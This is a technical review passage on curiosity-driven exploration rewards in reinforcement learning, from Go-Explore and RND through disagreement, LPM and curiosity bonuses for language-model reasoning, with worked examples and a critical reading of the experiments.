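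The comparison is a fair test of RND's reward but not of the whole method. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier workshop version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), that they had left out RND's other techniques, which had been critical to its final performance. The value of a bonus also depends on the agent that receives it. RND raised PPO's score in *Venture* from 0 to 1,859 but made no visible difference to Rainbow's. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may need less of a bonus to revisit rare events because it stores past experience and replays surprising parts of it more often.

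### Forgotten frontiers

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, proposed another reason why curious agents get stuck, which they call detachment. Collecting intrinsic reward uses it up. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, then happens to enter the eastern one and explores all of it. Unexplored rooms remain in the west, but the agent no longer earns any reward along the familiar path to them, and its network may have forgotten the way.

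A related problem, derailment, arises because agents explore by taking random actions throughout a game. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of being random and a frontier is 200 precise moves away, the agent gets there without taking a random action only 13 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive instead of computing a curiosity reward:

1. It picks a stored state, with a preference for promising ones.
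2. It returns there without exploring on the way.
3. It explores from that state, for example with random actions.
4. It adds any new kind of state to the archive, along with the actions that led there.

To keep the archive manageable, the algorithm shrinks each image to an 11-by-8 grid of coarse grey pixels and treats images with identical grids as the same state. A later training phase turns the best action sequences into a policy that can handle randomness.

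In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) reported that Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, almost four times the best earlier result under the same test conditions. It also beat the average human in all 11 games they considered hardest. However, Go-Explore returned to stored states by restoring a saved copy of the game. This removes both problems, but an RND agent cannot do it.

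Their robot simulation offers a better comparison. A robot arm got no reward until it put an object on a particular shelf. A control agent received a count-based curiosity reward that used the same grouping of states as Go-Explore. It never found a task reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. Go-Explore's ability to return reliably to earlier states is the likely cause of the difference, since both agents grouped states the same way. A physical robot would have to learn how to return instead of restoring a saved state, and Ecoffet and colleagues also developed a version that learns to do this.

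### Never Give Up and Agent57

An agent can also renew part of its curiosity reward between episodes. *Never Give Up* (2020) describes a memory that starts empty in every episode. At each step, the agent earns a larger bonus the more its observation differs from those in the memory. It then multiplies this bonus by a life-long novelty factor, which Pecháč and colleagues note comes from an RND model.

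Suppose the agent must cross three familiar rooms to reach a new one. With RND alone, it gets almost no bonus on the way. With the episodic memory, it gets a bonus the first time it enters each room in an episode, provided the life-long factor stays above zero. It gets little for circling through the same rooms, because they are already in the memory. If the life-long factor is 1 in the familiar rooms and 3 in the new one, the new room is still the most attractive. The agent therefore has a reason to travel back towards a frontier, although it may not remember the way. A screen that never repeats an image could also keep producing bonuses, because each image differs from everything in the memory. The design reduces this risk by comparing learned features meant to represent what the agent can control, but this doesn't help if the agent controls the screen.

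Agent57, which DeepMind built on Never Give Up in 2020, learns a family of policies that range from strongly curious to purely task-driven. A separate learning process chooses among them during training, much as Sutton had suggested for tuning his exploration bonus. Like RND, Agent57 estimates the two kinds of return separately. It scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, though Ecoffet and colleagues, evidently referring to Agent57, object that the test conditions were easier and mostly deterministic. The results show that an agent with a curiosity reward can do well across Atari, but not how much of the score is due to that reward.

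### What the mismatch estimates

Burda and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that the RND error resembles the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Such networks agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere, so the variance of their predictions is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved an exact connection for infinitely wide networks:

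½ × expected squared RND error = ensemble variance

One formula in the paper omits the factor ½, but the proof and a later theorem include it. The factor arises because both the predictor and the target start from random weights, which doubles the variance. The outputs of an infinitely wide network are statistically independent, even though they share its inner layers. An RND model with K outputs therefore gives estimates with the same distribution as an ensemble of K + 1 networks, but only one network has to be trained.

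The ensemble's variance depends on the inputs in the training data but not on their outcomes. Two inputs with the same training inputs around them get the same variance, even if one always leads to the same outcome and the other leads to a random one. The agent's uncertainty therefore depends on what it has observed and not on whether it can predict what follows.

Ensemble variance does not generally equal the variance that Bayesian inference would give. In a wide network, one function describes how similar the random starting outputs are for two inputs, and another describes how much training on one input changes the output for the other. A Bayesian posterior requires these two functions to match. Zanger and colleagues make them match by constructing a target that adds the missing part. The RND error then behaves like a random draw from the posterior with its mean shifted to zero. Adding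 this error to an estimate of the average prediction gives a plausible function that an agent could use for exploration.

In the simplest case, the predictor has trained on one observation, and a new observation has similarity ρ to it, where ρ = 1 means the two are identical. The variance remaining for the new observation is 1 − ρ² times its initial value, which is 19% when ρ = 0.9 and 100% when ρ = 0. Two images of white noise are usually much less similar than two views of one room, so training on one noise image removes little of the uncertainty about the next.

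In a small experiment with 10 training points and 5,000 test points, the gap between RND errors and ensemble variances shrank as the networks became wider, which supported the theory. But the experiment didn't involve an exploring agent, and the proof assumes networks that don't learn new features and that train to completion on a fixed set of data. Under these assumptions, the error on an observation falls to zero once the predictor has trained on it. A real agent's predictor gets only a few small updates on each observation, so some of the reward reflects unfinished training. Zanger and colleagues leave open what happens when the data keep changing, as they do whenever an agent explores.

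## Rewards that separate ignorance from noise

Random network distillation ignores random outcomes but misses changes in how the world works, such as the swapped wires of the lamp and the fan. Since 2016, researchers have also developed rewards that still use a model of what the agent's actions do, but are designed to exclude the part of the model's error that learning cannot remove. Some of these rewards measure how uncertain the model is or how much it improves, while others estimate the noise and remove it.

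The fair coin, which earns an error-seeking agent 0.25 per flip, is a convenient test for all of them.

### Information gain in a neural network

Storck and colleagues' agent measured information gain with a table of counts, which is impractical for continuous sensor values. The state and action of one simulated walking robot take 26 numbers to describe, and dividing each into only ten intervals gives a table of 10²⁶ entries. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, used a Bayesian neural network as the world model instead. An ordinary network has a single value for each of its weights. A Bayesian network has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each weight, so it represents a whole range of possible models. The reward is the divergence between the network's beliefs after and before an observation:

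r_int = D_KL[beliefs after ‖ beliefs before]

Computing this exactly is infeasible for a large network. VIME treats the weights as independent and normally distributed, and approximates the update with a single step of size λ. The part of the reward that comes from changes in the means is then

½ λ² Σ σᵢ² gᵢ²

where gᵢ is how strongly the observation pulls on the mean of weight i. A coin never stops pulling, because every flip lands 0.5 away from the best prediction. The reward falls only because σ shrinks as the network becomes more certain.

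Suppose the network's only weight is its prediction for the coin, starting with μ = 0.5 and σ = 1. With exact inference and a correct estimate of the coin's noise, the agent earns 0.48 nats for the first flip, 0.005 for the 101st and 0.00005 for the 10,001st. If the approximation leaves σ too large, the agent keeps earning more than it should.

VIME also divides each reward by a typical value from recent attempts, so that curiosity doesn't fade as learning slows. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this does no harm because all the divergences become alike once the model has learned everything, but the divergences for a coin and a wall remain unequal. In the example, after 100 observations of each, another coin flip changes the beliefs about 200 times as much as another look at the wall. Dividing both rewards by the same number leaves that ratio unchanged, so once nothing else is left to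 learn, the agent still prefers the coin, and the coin's rescaled reward no longer shrinks.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three tasks in which the agent earned a reward only for success: driving a car out of a valley, swinging a pole upright and making a simulated cheetah run forward. Agents that explored by randomly varying their movements almost never succeeded. Agents rewarded for the squared prediction error of the same kind of network also did poorly, while VIME succeeded in most cases. The results show that information gain can guide exploration, but they don't show whether VIME resists noise, because none of the tasks contained a noisy TV.

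*VIME* also links information gain to compression progress. If the network's approximation is exact, the bits saved by updating the model equal the divergence used for information gain, but with the old and new beliefs swapped. Which version the agent used made no significant difference in the experiments.

*Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) repeated the comparison on three tasks and also found that VIME clearly beat random variation. A Bayesian network that better approximated its uncertainty improved exploration considerably on all three, which suggests that VIME's original approximation had limited it. But information gain is not always the best choice. According to *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), a simpler bonus that counts visits to groups of similar states did about as well as VIME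 on the car task, worse on the cheetah task and better on a task in which a simulated swimmer gathers objects.

### Disagreement among several models

A Bayesian network is costly to train on images. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, instead trained five ordinary models, each with different starting weights and its own random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

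r_int = average of ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖² over the models

Here fₖ is the prediction of model k and f̄ is the average prediction. If the agent has never pressed the lamp's switch, the five models' predictions for a flash might be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a reward of 0.08. After enough presses they all predict 1, and the reward is zero.

For the coin, each model learns to predict the share of heads in its own sample. If each model averages over all its data, the variance between models after n flips is about 0.25/n, which is 0.0025 after 100 flips and 0.000025 after 10,000. If each model instead moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each flip it trains on, and the models train on different flips, the variance stays at about 0.013 indefinitely.

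Models trained on squared error predict only the average outcome. Suppose one kind of machine always leaves a ball in place, and another throws it one metre to the left or right with equal probability. The ball's average position is the same for both, so the models can agree on it even if the agent doesn't know which kind of machine it is looking at.

The reward also doesn't depend on what happens. If someone swaps the wires of the lamp and the fan, all five models make the same wrong prediction, so the agent earns nothing for pressing a switch until some of the models begin to relearn. The advantage is that the agent can compute the reward before it acts. It can then work backwards through the models to find which small change in the action would increase their disagreement, much as Schmidhuber's 1990 controller did with predicted pain.

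Pathak and colleagues tested disagreement on images of handwritten digits. A zero always led to another zero, while a one led to a random digit from two to nine. Prediction error stayed higher for the ones, whereas disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In the maze, the two rewards worked about equally well without the television, and disagreement worked better with it. Disagreement also did better in Atari games that randomly repeated the agent's previous action.

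They then used a robot arm that had to choose where to touch a table, at what angle, and whether to push or grasp, which gave it about 1.6 million possible actions. After 700 interactions, the agent trained on disagreement touched objects it had not seen before in about 67 per cent of attempts, compared with 17 per cent for random actions and 1 per cent for an agent trained on prediction error. However, the disagreement agent adjusted its actions directly through its models, while the prediction-error agent learned by trial and error, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference is due to the reward.

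### Planning towards disagreement

An agent that learns only from real experience discovers that a place was informative after it has been there, when the place is already less informative. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, describe Plan2Explore, which looks for disagreement inside a world model first:

1. The agent trains a world model on the images it has collected. The model compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how this list will change.
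2. It trains five small networks to predict the features of the next image from the model's state and an action.
3. It imagines many sequences of actions inside the world model and trains the controller to reach states where the five networks disagree.
4. It carries out the controller's policy in the real environment, adds the new images to its data and repeats the process.

Sekar and colleagues split total uncertainty into information gain and noise. They assume that the noise is the same everywhere, so the agent can compare actions by total uncertainty alone. Total uncertainty has no convenient formula, so they use the variance of the five predictions in its place.

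In tests of Plan2Explore on 20 control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk or balance a pole, agents first explored without task rewards. A new controller then learned each task entirely inside the world model. Plan2Explore averaged 564 points, compared with 489 for a similar agent rewarded for prediction error and 342 for random exploration. An agent that received the task rewards throughout averaged 695.

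Plan2Explore beat the error-seeking agent on 12 of the 20 tasks, and about half of the difference in their averages comes from one task, swinging up a pendulum. Random exploration beat Plan2Explore on all three tasks in which a robot finger turns an object. The simulations had no noisy TV, so any advantage of rewarding disagreement instead of prediction error was less likely to appear.

Planning made a larger difference than the choice of reward. In a second test, the agents explored eight of the tasks without rewards and then practised each one briefly with its reward. Plan2Explore averaged 644 points, and the error-seeking agent, which also planned inside a world model, averaged 538. An agent that sought disagreement but could look only one step beyond situations it had already experienced averaged 259. Each result comes from three runs.

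### Measuring what an observation adds

Improvement can also be measured with and without a piece of data, instead of before and after training. Gheshlaghi Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019), in *World Discovery Models*, use this idea in a method called NDIGO. A single model predicts an observation H steps in the future twice, once with the latest observation oₜ and once without it. The reward is the difference in surprisal:

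r_int = −log p(oₜ₊ₕ | history without oₜ) + log p(oₜ₊ₕ | history with oₜ)

Suppose a ball is in one of four closed boxes. When the agent opens a box and sees the ball, the probability it assigns to seeing the ball there on the next look rises from 1/4 to 1, so the reward is 2 bits. On a screen of white noise, the current image doesn't help the model predict the next one. The next image's surprisal is large but nearly the same with or without the current image, so the reward is close to zero.

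For the coin, the reward depends on whether the result stays visible. If the agent flips the coin and leaves it on the table, seeing heads lets the model predict that the next image will also show heads. The agent therefore earns 1 bit per flip, however well it knows the coin. Likewise, a television that shows one of eight random pictures until the agent presses the remote again yields 3 bits per press. The reward measures what the agent learns about the current state of the world as well as about how the world works. Elmoznino and colleagues show that the resulting errors in NDIGO's estimate of information gain do not disappear with more data.

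Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested NDIGO in simple two-dimensional worlds that the agent could only partly see. They judged exploration by how well a separately trained network could work out the true state of the world from the agent's internal representation. NDIGO did better on this measure than other information-seeking methods, particularly when the world contained noise. The measure suits their aim better than a game score would, because an agent can score well without knowing much about its surroundings.

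*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* comes closer to Schmidhuber's idea of learning progress. Kuno Kim and colleagues reward the agent for the difference between the errors of an old and a new model:

r_int = error of old model − error of new model

To avoid storing many versions, they keep one old model whose weights are a slow-moving average of the new model's past weights. After each update, each weight in the old model becomes 99.95 per cent of its previous value plus 0.05 per cent of the new model's value, so the average reaches back about 2,000 updates. Once both models predict 0.5 for the coin, the reward is about zero.

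The slow average makes small improvements easier to detect, but it also prolongs the reward. Suppose the new model learns in a single step that the switch makes the lamp flash, and the old model's prediction moves in proportion to its weights. After another 2,000 updates, the old model's squared error is still 0.14, so the agent keeps earning reward for a flash the new model already predicts correctly.

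Kim and colleagues placed an agent in the middle of a simulated room with four sections, only one of which it could watch at a time. Coloured spheres in the sections stood still, moved back and forth, moved at random or followed more complicated rules. In peekaboo, for example, a sphere hid when the agent looked at it and came back out when the agent looked away. The agent rewarded for progress divided its attention among the complicated but learnable behaviours, and its model learned them better than the models of agents using RND or disagreement did. The agents had to choose what to watch, which is easier than finding a distant part of an unknown world.

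### Estimating the noise and removing it

Subtracting the noise from the agent's error requires an estimate of the noise, which Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues get from the world model itself. The model has two outputs, a prediction f of the next observation and a variance Σ, and the reward is

r_int = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² − λ Σ(s, a)

For the coin, f learns to predict 0.5 and Σ learns to predict 0.25, so with λ = 1 the average reward is zero. Predicting Σ adds only a modest amount of computation, since both outputs can share most of one network.

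The model has to learn Σ from its own errors, which can mislead the agent. The usual training loss for such a network is proportional to e²/Σ + log Σ, where e² is the squared error. For a given prediction, this loss is lowest when Σ equals the average squared error, whatever the cause of that error. If the model learns Σ faster than f, Σ includes error that the model could still reduce, and the agent loses interest in the lamp too soon. If the model learns Σ more slowly, the agent stays interested in the coin until Σ catches up. When the model lacks the capacity to learn a pattern, Σ eventually includes that error too, so the agent ignores the digits of π.

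In 2022, Daniel Jarrett and colleagues proposed curiosity in hindsight. After each outcome, one network computes a variable z that is meant to contain the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the earlier observation, the action and z. The agent receives a reward when the reconstruction is poor.

For the coin, z can record heads or tails, so the second network reconstructs the result perfectly and the reward is zero. If z could also record whether the lamp flashed, the agent would never receive a reward. Training therefore penalises any statistical connection between z and the earlier observation and action. Whether the lamp flashes depends on whether the agent pressed the switch, so z must not record the flash, and the second network has to learn how the switch affects the lamp.

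If this penalty is too weak, z reveals things the agent should learn. If it is too strong, z leaves out some of the noise, and a television can attract the agent again. The method requires extra networks to compute z and to check that z is independent of what came before.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

In 2025, Hou and colleagues returned to rewarding improvement with Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). Like the 1991 system, it has one network that predicts the world and another that predicts the first network's error:

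1. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action.
2. The agent computes ε, the logarithm of the mean squared error over all components of the observation.
3. It stores the observation, the action and ε in a short queue.
4. At regular intervals, training updates both networks. The error model g learns from the queue what log error the previous version of the dynamics model typically made.
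5. The reward is the expected error of the previous version minus the actual error of the current one:

r_int = g(o, a) − ε

For the coin, the dynamics model predicts 0.5, and ε is log 0.25 = −1.39 on every flip. Once the error model learns this value, the reward is zero. If the errors vary from one observation to the next, individual rewards are positive or negative but average to zero.

The logarithm makes the reward independent of the units of measurement, because changing the units adds the same constant to both terms. But it also rewards tiny improvements as much as large ones when they reduce the error by the same proportion. If each update halves the lamp's squared error, the agent earns log 2 ≈ 0.69 per update, whether the error falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.001 to 0.0005. The reward reaches zero only when the error stops falling in relative terms.

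The reward can also penalize an agent at first for entering a new place. Suppose the error model has learned to predict a squared error of 0.01 in familiar rooms, and it predicts the same for a new room where the actual error is 1. The agent's first reward there is log 0.01 − log 1 = −4.6. The reward becomes positive only after the error model has adjusted and the dynamics model has improved. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, Hou and colleagues saw the reward rise sharply when the agent reached a new region, so the initial penalty does not necessarily keep an agent away.

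### What the theorems establish

Hou and colleagues prove two theorems that relate an idealised version of this reward to information gain. Let θ stand for the parameters of the dynamics model and D for the data. The theorems assume that the probability of the data depends on θ only through the mean squared error:

log p(D | θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + constant

with c > 0. The idealised reward is

r = E[log MSE(θ)] − log MSE(θ_D)

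E is the average over the agent's beliefs about θ before it sees the data. The parameters θ_D must fit the data at least as well as the agent's updated beliefs do on average, and the best-fitting parameters always meet this condition.

By the first theorem, the reward satisfies r ≥ information gain / c and is zero when the information gain is zero. Conversely, zero reward implies zero information gain if different parameters can be told apart by their errors. For example, suppose c = 1 and two models that are equally likely beforehand have errors of 1 and 0.25 on the data. Their updated probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so the information gain is 0.19 nats. The reward is 0.69, which is above 0.19, as the theorem requires.

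Hou and colleagues conclude that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, meaning that the reward rises as information gain rises. A lower bound doesn't guarantee this. With c = 1, information gains of 1 and 2 could have rewards of 5 and 3, respectively, and the agent would prefer the less informative data.

The second theorem shows why LPM needs an expected error. A simpler reward would compare the new model with one particular old model. Hou and colleagues show that this reward can be negative even when the agent has gained information, because the old model might happen to fit the data better than θ_D. This cannot happen if θ_D is the best-fitting model, which is what they aim for in practice. Even then, the lower bound fails without the average. If the old model in the example is already the better of the two, the simpler reward is zero although the agent has gained 0.19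 nats.

The theorems also concern an average over all the models the agent considers possible, whereas the working algorithm's error model averages the recent errors of a single network. The proofs therefore make the design plausible, but only experiments can show whether it resists noise in practice.

### Experiments with LPM

In a version of the digit test, LPM's reward fell to zero for both starting digits after about 150 training steps. Variance subtraction took about 400 steps and rewarded the two cases differently along the way. EDT, which rewards observations that seem many steps away from earlier ones in the same episode, continued to favour the random digits.

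Hou and colleagues then measured exploration in a three-dimensional maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Averaged over ten runs, LPM visited 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method in both cases. EDT did best in the version without noise, with 1,276. LPM averaged 1,348 over all three versions, which implies about 1,270 without noise. Since noise should not help an agent explore, LPM's higher scores in the noisy mazes suggest that the results vary considerably from run to run.

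They also tested the methods in Mountain Car, the simulation in which ICM had done so badly. The table shows the percentage of the 100 bins of position and speed that each agent visited, averaged over five runs. EME is another method that rewards distance between observations.

| Method | Without noise | With noise the agent can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement | 91% | 61% |
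| EDT | 82% | 54% |
| EME | 89% | 32% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Variance subtraction | 33% | 13% |

LPM's score dropped the least when the researchers added noise, but without noise it explored less than four of the other methods, including ICM. With noise, LPM led disagreement by only 6 points, and its own results had a spread of about 15 points. Variance subtraction did poorly even without noise, so its low score can't be due to noise alone.

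In the Atari test, each game had two extra actions that only replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM earned the highest score in four of six games. With the noise, its score fell by 3.9 per cent in *Space Invaders* and 4.7 per cent in *Up'n Down* and rose by 0.3 per cent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME had been the best method in *Space Invaders* without noise, but scored nothing with it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. The original RND experiment ran for nearly two billion frames, so this much shorter test shows that LPM starts faster but not that it reaches a better final result.

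### Comparing the remedies

| Method | Basis of the reward | Long-run reward for the coin | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIME | Change in beliefs about the model's weights | Shrinks like 1/n, before rescaling | A Bayesian network | Needs accurate estimates of uncertainty |
| Disagreement | Variance of several predictions | Shrinks like 1/n | Several models | Misses errors that all the models share |
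| Plan2Explore | Disagreement in imagined futures | Shrinks like 1/n | A world model and five small networks | Depends on the quality of the world model |
| NDIGO | How much the latest observation helps to predict a later one | Zero if the result vanishes, 1 bit if it stays visible | Two predictions for each reward | Rewards random changes that last |
| Progress against an averaged old model | Fall in error | About zero | A second copy of the model | Reward continues after learning ends |
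| Variance subtraction | Error minus predicted noise | Zero if λ = 1 | A second output | Can subtract error that learning would remove |
| Curiosity in hindsight | Error after accounting for chance | Zero | Networks that isolate the noise | Hard to separate chance from what the agent could learn |
| LPM | Expected earlier log error minus current log error | Zero on average | An error model | Can penalise the first visit to a new place |

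The coin is an easy case because a model needs only one number to describe it. A model of a television that shows random photographs has to learn the average of many images, and the agent can earn a reward for watching until it does. This may explain why disagreement lost a third of its coverage in the noisy Mountain Car, although its reward for noise should eventually vanish.

The experimental comparisons are less reliable than the calculations, because most of the results in this section come from researchers testing their own method against versions of rival methods that they ran themselves. The repetition of VIME's experiments is more independent, but it was meant to show that a new kind of Bayesian network worked better. Disagreement has had tougher tests, as a baseline in two studies. It resisted noise only partly in Hou and colleagues' Mountain Car test, and it did worse than progress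 in Kim and colleagues' simulated room.

Hou and colleagues compared LPM with rewards for error, novelty and disagreement, but not with any earlier reward for learning progress. Their results support rewarding improvement in noisy environments. Testing whether LPM's logarithm and error model add anything would require comparing it with the 1991 reward and the averaged old model in the same environments.

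## Curiosity rewards in language models and other sequence models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so an agent built on one can compute surprisal without training a separate world model. When the environment returns text, such as the output of a command, high surprisal means that the agent failed to predict the world, as with earlier curious agents. But the agent also writes some of the text itself, and high surprisal there means only that it wrote something it was unlikely to write.

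### Bonuses for unlikely answers

Developers often train language models to reason by giving them mathematics problems and using a program to check each final answer. The models tend to settle early on a few lines of reasoning and stop trying others. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to reward rare kinds of reasoning by counting them, but their method put most solutions into the same few groups. They then used the average surprisal of the model's own tokens as a curiosity bonus:

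B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

Here q is the question, the o's are the T tokens of the solution, and π is the model that wrote them. The total reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the reward for the answer, α scales the bonus, κ caps it, and ω is a weight that normally falls during training.

Suppose the base reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with α = ω = 1 and κ = 2. Correct solutions with average surprisals of 0.1 and 0.4 then receive 1.1 and 1.4, while wrong solutions with the same surprisals receive −0.9 and −0.6. The reward is highest for unlikely solutions that are correct and lowest for confident mistakes. The cap keeps the reward for a wrong answer at −0.5 or below, however high its surprisal.

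Dai and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several solutions to the same question. The bonus raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent. On each of the two 30-problem sets from AIME, an American competition, the gain was 2.5 points, or less than one extra problem solved per attempt at the set. The results table doesn't show how much accuracy varied between training runs. The 50.6 per cent figure also came from the best of four schedules for ω, which were compared on the same test problems.

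With a constant ω, average accuracy was 48.2 per cent, the same as without the bonus. A world model's errors shrink as it learns, but the language model can keep its bonus by remaining unpredictable. B, averaged over the model's own solutions, is roughly the entropy of its output per token. With a constant ω, that entropy kept fluctuating and training didn't settle. GRPO may add to the problem, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a group consists of two correct solutions that earn 1.1 and 1.2, their rewards become −1 and +1, so training discourages a correct solution for being more predictable than the other.

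The bonus helped the model's confidence track its accuracy. Correct solutions at first had lower surprisal than wrong ones, a gap that disappeared during training without the bonus but remained with it.

Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus for disagreement between predictions. They used PPO, which trains a critic to predict the final reward from an unfinished solution, and gave the critic several outputs trained on different samples. The bonus was the standard deviation of these outputs. Average accuracy rose from 46.5 per cent to 48.6 with 16 outputs, but only to 46.6 with two. Unlike the surprisal bonus, this bonus is based on predictions of something outside the model, the reward from the checking program.

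### Prediction error and progress in WorldLLM

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, rewarded an agent for surprisal in the environment's text. They used a simple text world where water grows plants and grown plants feed animals. The world model is a small language model with fixed weights. It improves because its prompt contains a list of hypotheses in plain English, which the system revises in rounds:

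1. An experimenter, a small network trained by reinforcement learning, acts in the world and collects observations.
2. A language model reads the latest observations and proposes a new list of hypotheses.
3. The system checks how probable the world model finds those observations with the new list in its prompt. It accepts any improvement and occasionally a slightly worse list.
4. The experimenter receives its curiosity reward and learns what to try next.

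Levy and colleagues compared three rewards. The first was surprisal. The second was the absolute change in an observation's log probability between the old and new hypotheses. The third averaged this change over time for each of six hand-defined event types. The table shows how much the hypotheses improved predictions over a whole run, averaged across eight runs. A score of 0 means no improvement over a prompt without hypotheses, and 1 means perfect prediction throughout.

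| Experimenter's reward | Moving | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Surprisal | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Progress on each observation | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Progress by type of event | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Rewarding progress on individual observations failed because this world model's predictions change only when the system accepts a new list. The share of accepted proposals fell from about 20 per cent to 2 per cent. At 2 per cent, with five proposals per round, about nine rounds in ten bring no change and therefore no reward. The experimenter had earned its early rewards for moving around, so it collected mostly movements, and the hypotheses came to cover little else.

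Surprisal also had an advantage in this world because descriptions of complicated events were longer and harder for the language model to predict, so the reward led the experimenter towards the events that were most useful to observe. Levy and colleagues don't expect this to hold in more complex environments. The experiment shows how hard learning progress can be to estimate, but it doesn't test the main advantage of learning progress over prediction error, because the world didn't contain a noisy TV.

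The hypotheses were often just lists of examples. When Levy and colleagues reworded the environment's messages, the hypotheses no longer helped predict the growth of plants or animals. A model fine-tuned on the same observations still predicted some of these events, especially the growth of large animals.

### Adding a sense of what is interesting

Disagreement rewards a robot for anything its models can't yet predict, including pointless movements. On a simulated desk with drawers, buttons and blocks, a robot using Plan2Explore mostly stretched its arm. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, combined disagreement with a judgement of interest from GPT-4, much as OMNI had used a language model to filter tasks:

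1. An agent explores with Plan2Explore and collects images.
2. GPT-4 compares pairs of images and picks the more interesting one.
3. A network learns from these choices to give any image an interest score.
4. A second agent explores, and its world model learns to predict the score.

The second agent's reward is

r = interest + β × disagreement

The weight β is small while the predicted interest is low and increases when it passes a threshold. The agent therefore heads for something interesting, such as a key, and then tries actions with uncertain results.

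In two dungeon tasks, this agent picked up keys, opened locks and completed the task more often than an agent using Plan2Explore. On the desk, it handled most objects more often than agents using Plan2Explore or RND did, although this result comes from only three runs. The researchers had written the description of the desk for GPT-4, but a description written by GPT-4 worked about as well.

With only the interest score as its reward and no disagreement term, the agent carried a key to a chest and then hovered beside it instead of opening it. Standing there with the key had a high interest score, and opening the chest ended the episode. If the score is 0.8 per step and γ = 0.99, hovering forever gives a discounted return of 80. An interest score doesn't fall as the agent learns, so it can't produce boredom.

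The world model learned during exploration also helped the agent learn the dungeon tasks later. On one task, Sancaktar and colleagues report that the agent needed about a hundredth of the more than 20 million steps that PPO needed from scratch. That comparison leaves out half a million steps of exploration and another half million spent collecting images for GPT-4. Including those steps reduces the advantage to a factor of roughly 17.

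### Surprise about hypotheses

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that receives a collection of scientific datasets and a programming environment, but no research question. The system proposes hypotheses and tests them on the data. It samples a language model repeatedly to estimate the model's belief in each hypothesis before and after the test, and the distance between the two beliefs is the reward. A tree search uses these rewards to decide which line of inquiry to extend.

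Suppose the model judges a hypothesis true in 3 of 10 samples before the test and in 9 of 10 afterwards. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the divergence is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.7) = 1.15 bits

This reward also measures information gain, but it uses a language model's stated beliefs instead of Storck and colleagues' table of counts. The reward is small for a result the model expected, even if that result matters to science.

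In a human study, two-thirds of the discoveries that the system rated as surprising also surprised people. But a surprising finding can still be false. If the system tests 1,000 false hypotheses and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking true in the data, about 50 will look true. Those would be among the most surprising results, so the search would favour them. The system therefore needs a separate check, such as testing its discoveries on new data.

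### Learning progress from a frozen model

Measuring learning progress usually requires updating a world model while the agent explores. A sequence model trained on many worlds can avoid this through in-context learning, in which its predictions improve as it reads the record of the current world while its weights stay fixed. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to explore using only a frozen model's predictions. They judged exploration by how much information it gained about θ, the hidden facts that differ from one world to another.

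They proposed a reward that compares predictions of all later observations with and without the latest one:

r_sum = Σ [log ρ(later observation | record) − log ρ(later observation | record without sₜ)]

Here ρ is the frozen model, sₜ is the latest observation, and the sum runs to the end of the episode. NDIGO made the same comparison for a single later observation.

Their main negative result is that no reward computed from a finite number of the frozen model's probabilities has an expected value equal to the information gain in every environment where outcomes are partly random and each state influences the next. The proof constructs environments in which the expected reward is the same but the information gain differs.

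Part of r_sum's error comes from random changes that last. Like NDIGO's reward, r_sum rewards the agent for every random picture that stays on a television screen. A longer episode doesn't remove this error. The theorem rules out a formula that is exact everywhere, but a biased reward could still be useful.

Computing r_dl, the learning progress on the observation just made, requires the model to predict the same transition again with the result already in its record. But the frozen model predicts only what follows the current state, and the agent has usually left the state where that transition began.

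Both problems disappear if an action's result depends on θ but not on the current state, as when a scientist chooses among separate experiments. The model can then predict the result of repeating the last action, which gives r_dl. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the expected rewards lie on either side of the information gain:

r_sum ≤ information gain ≤ r_dl

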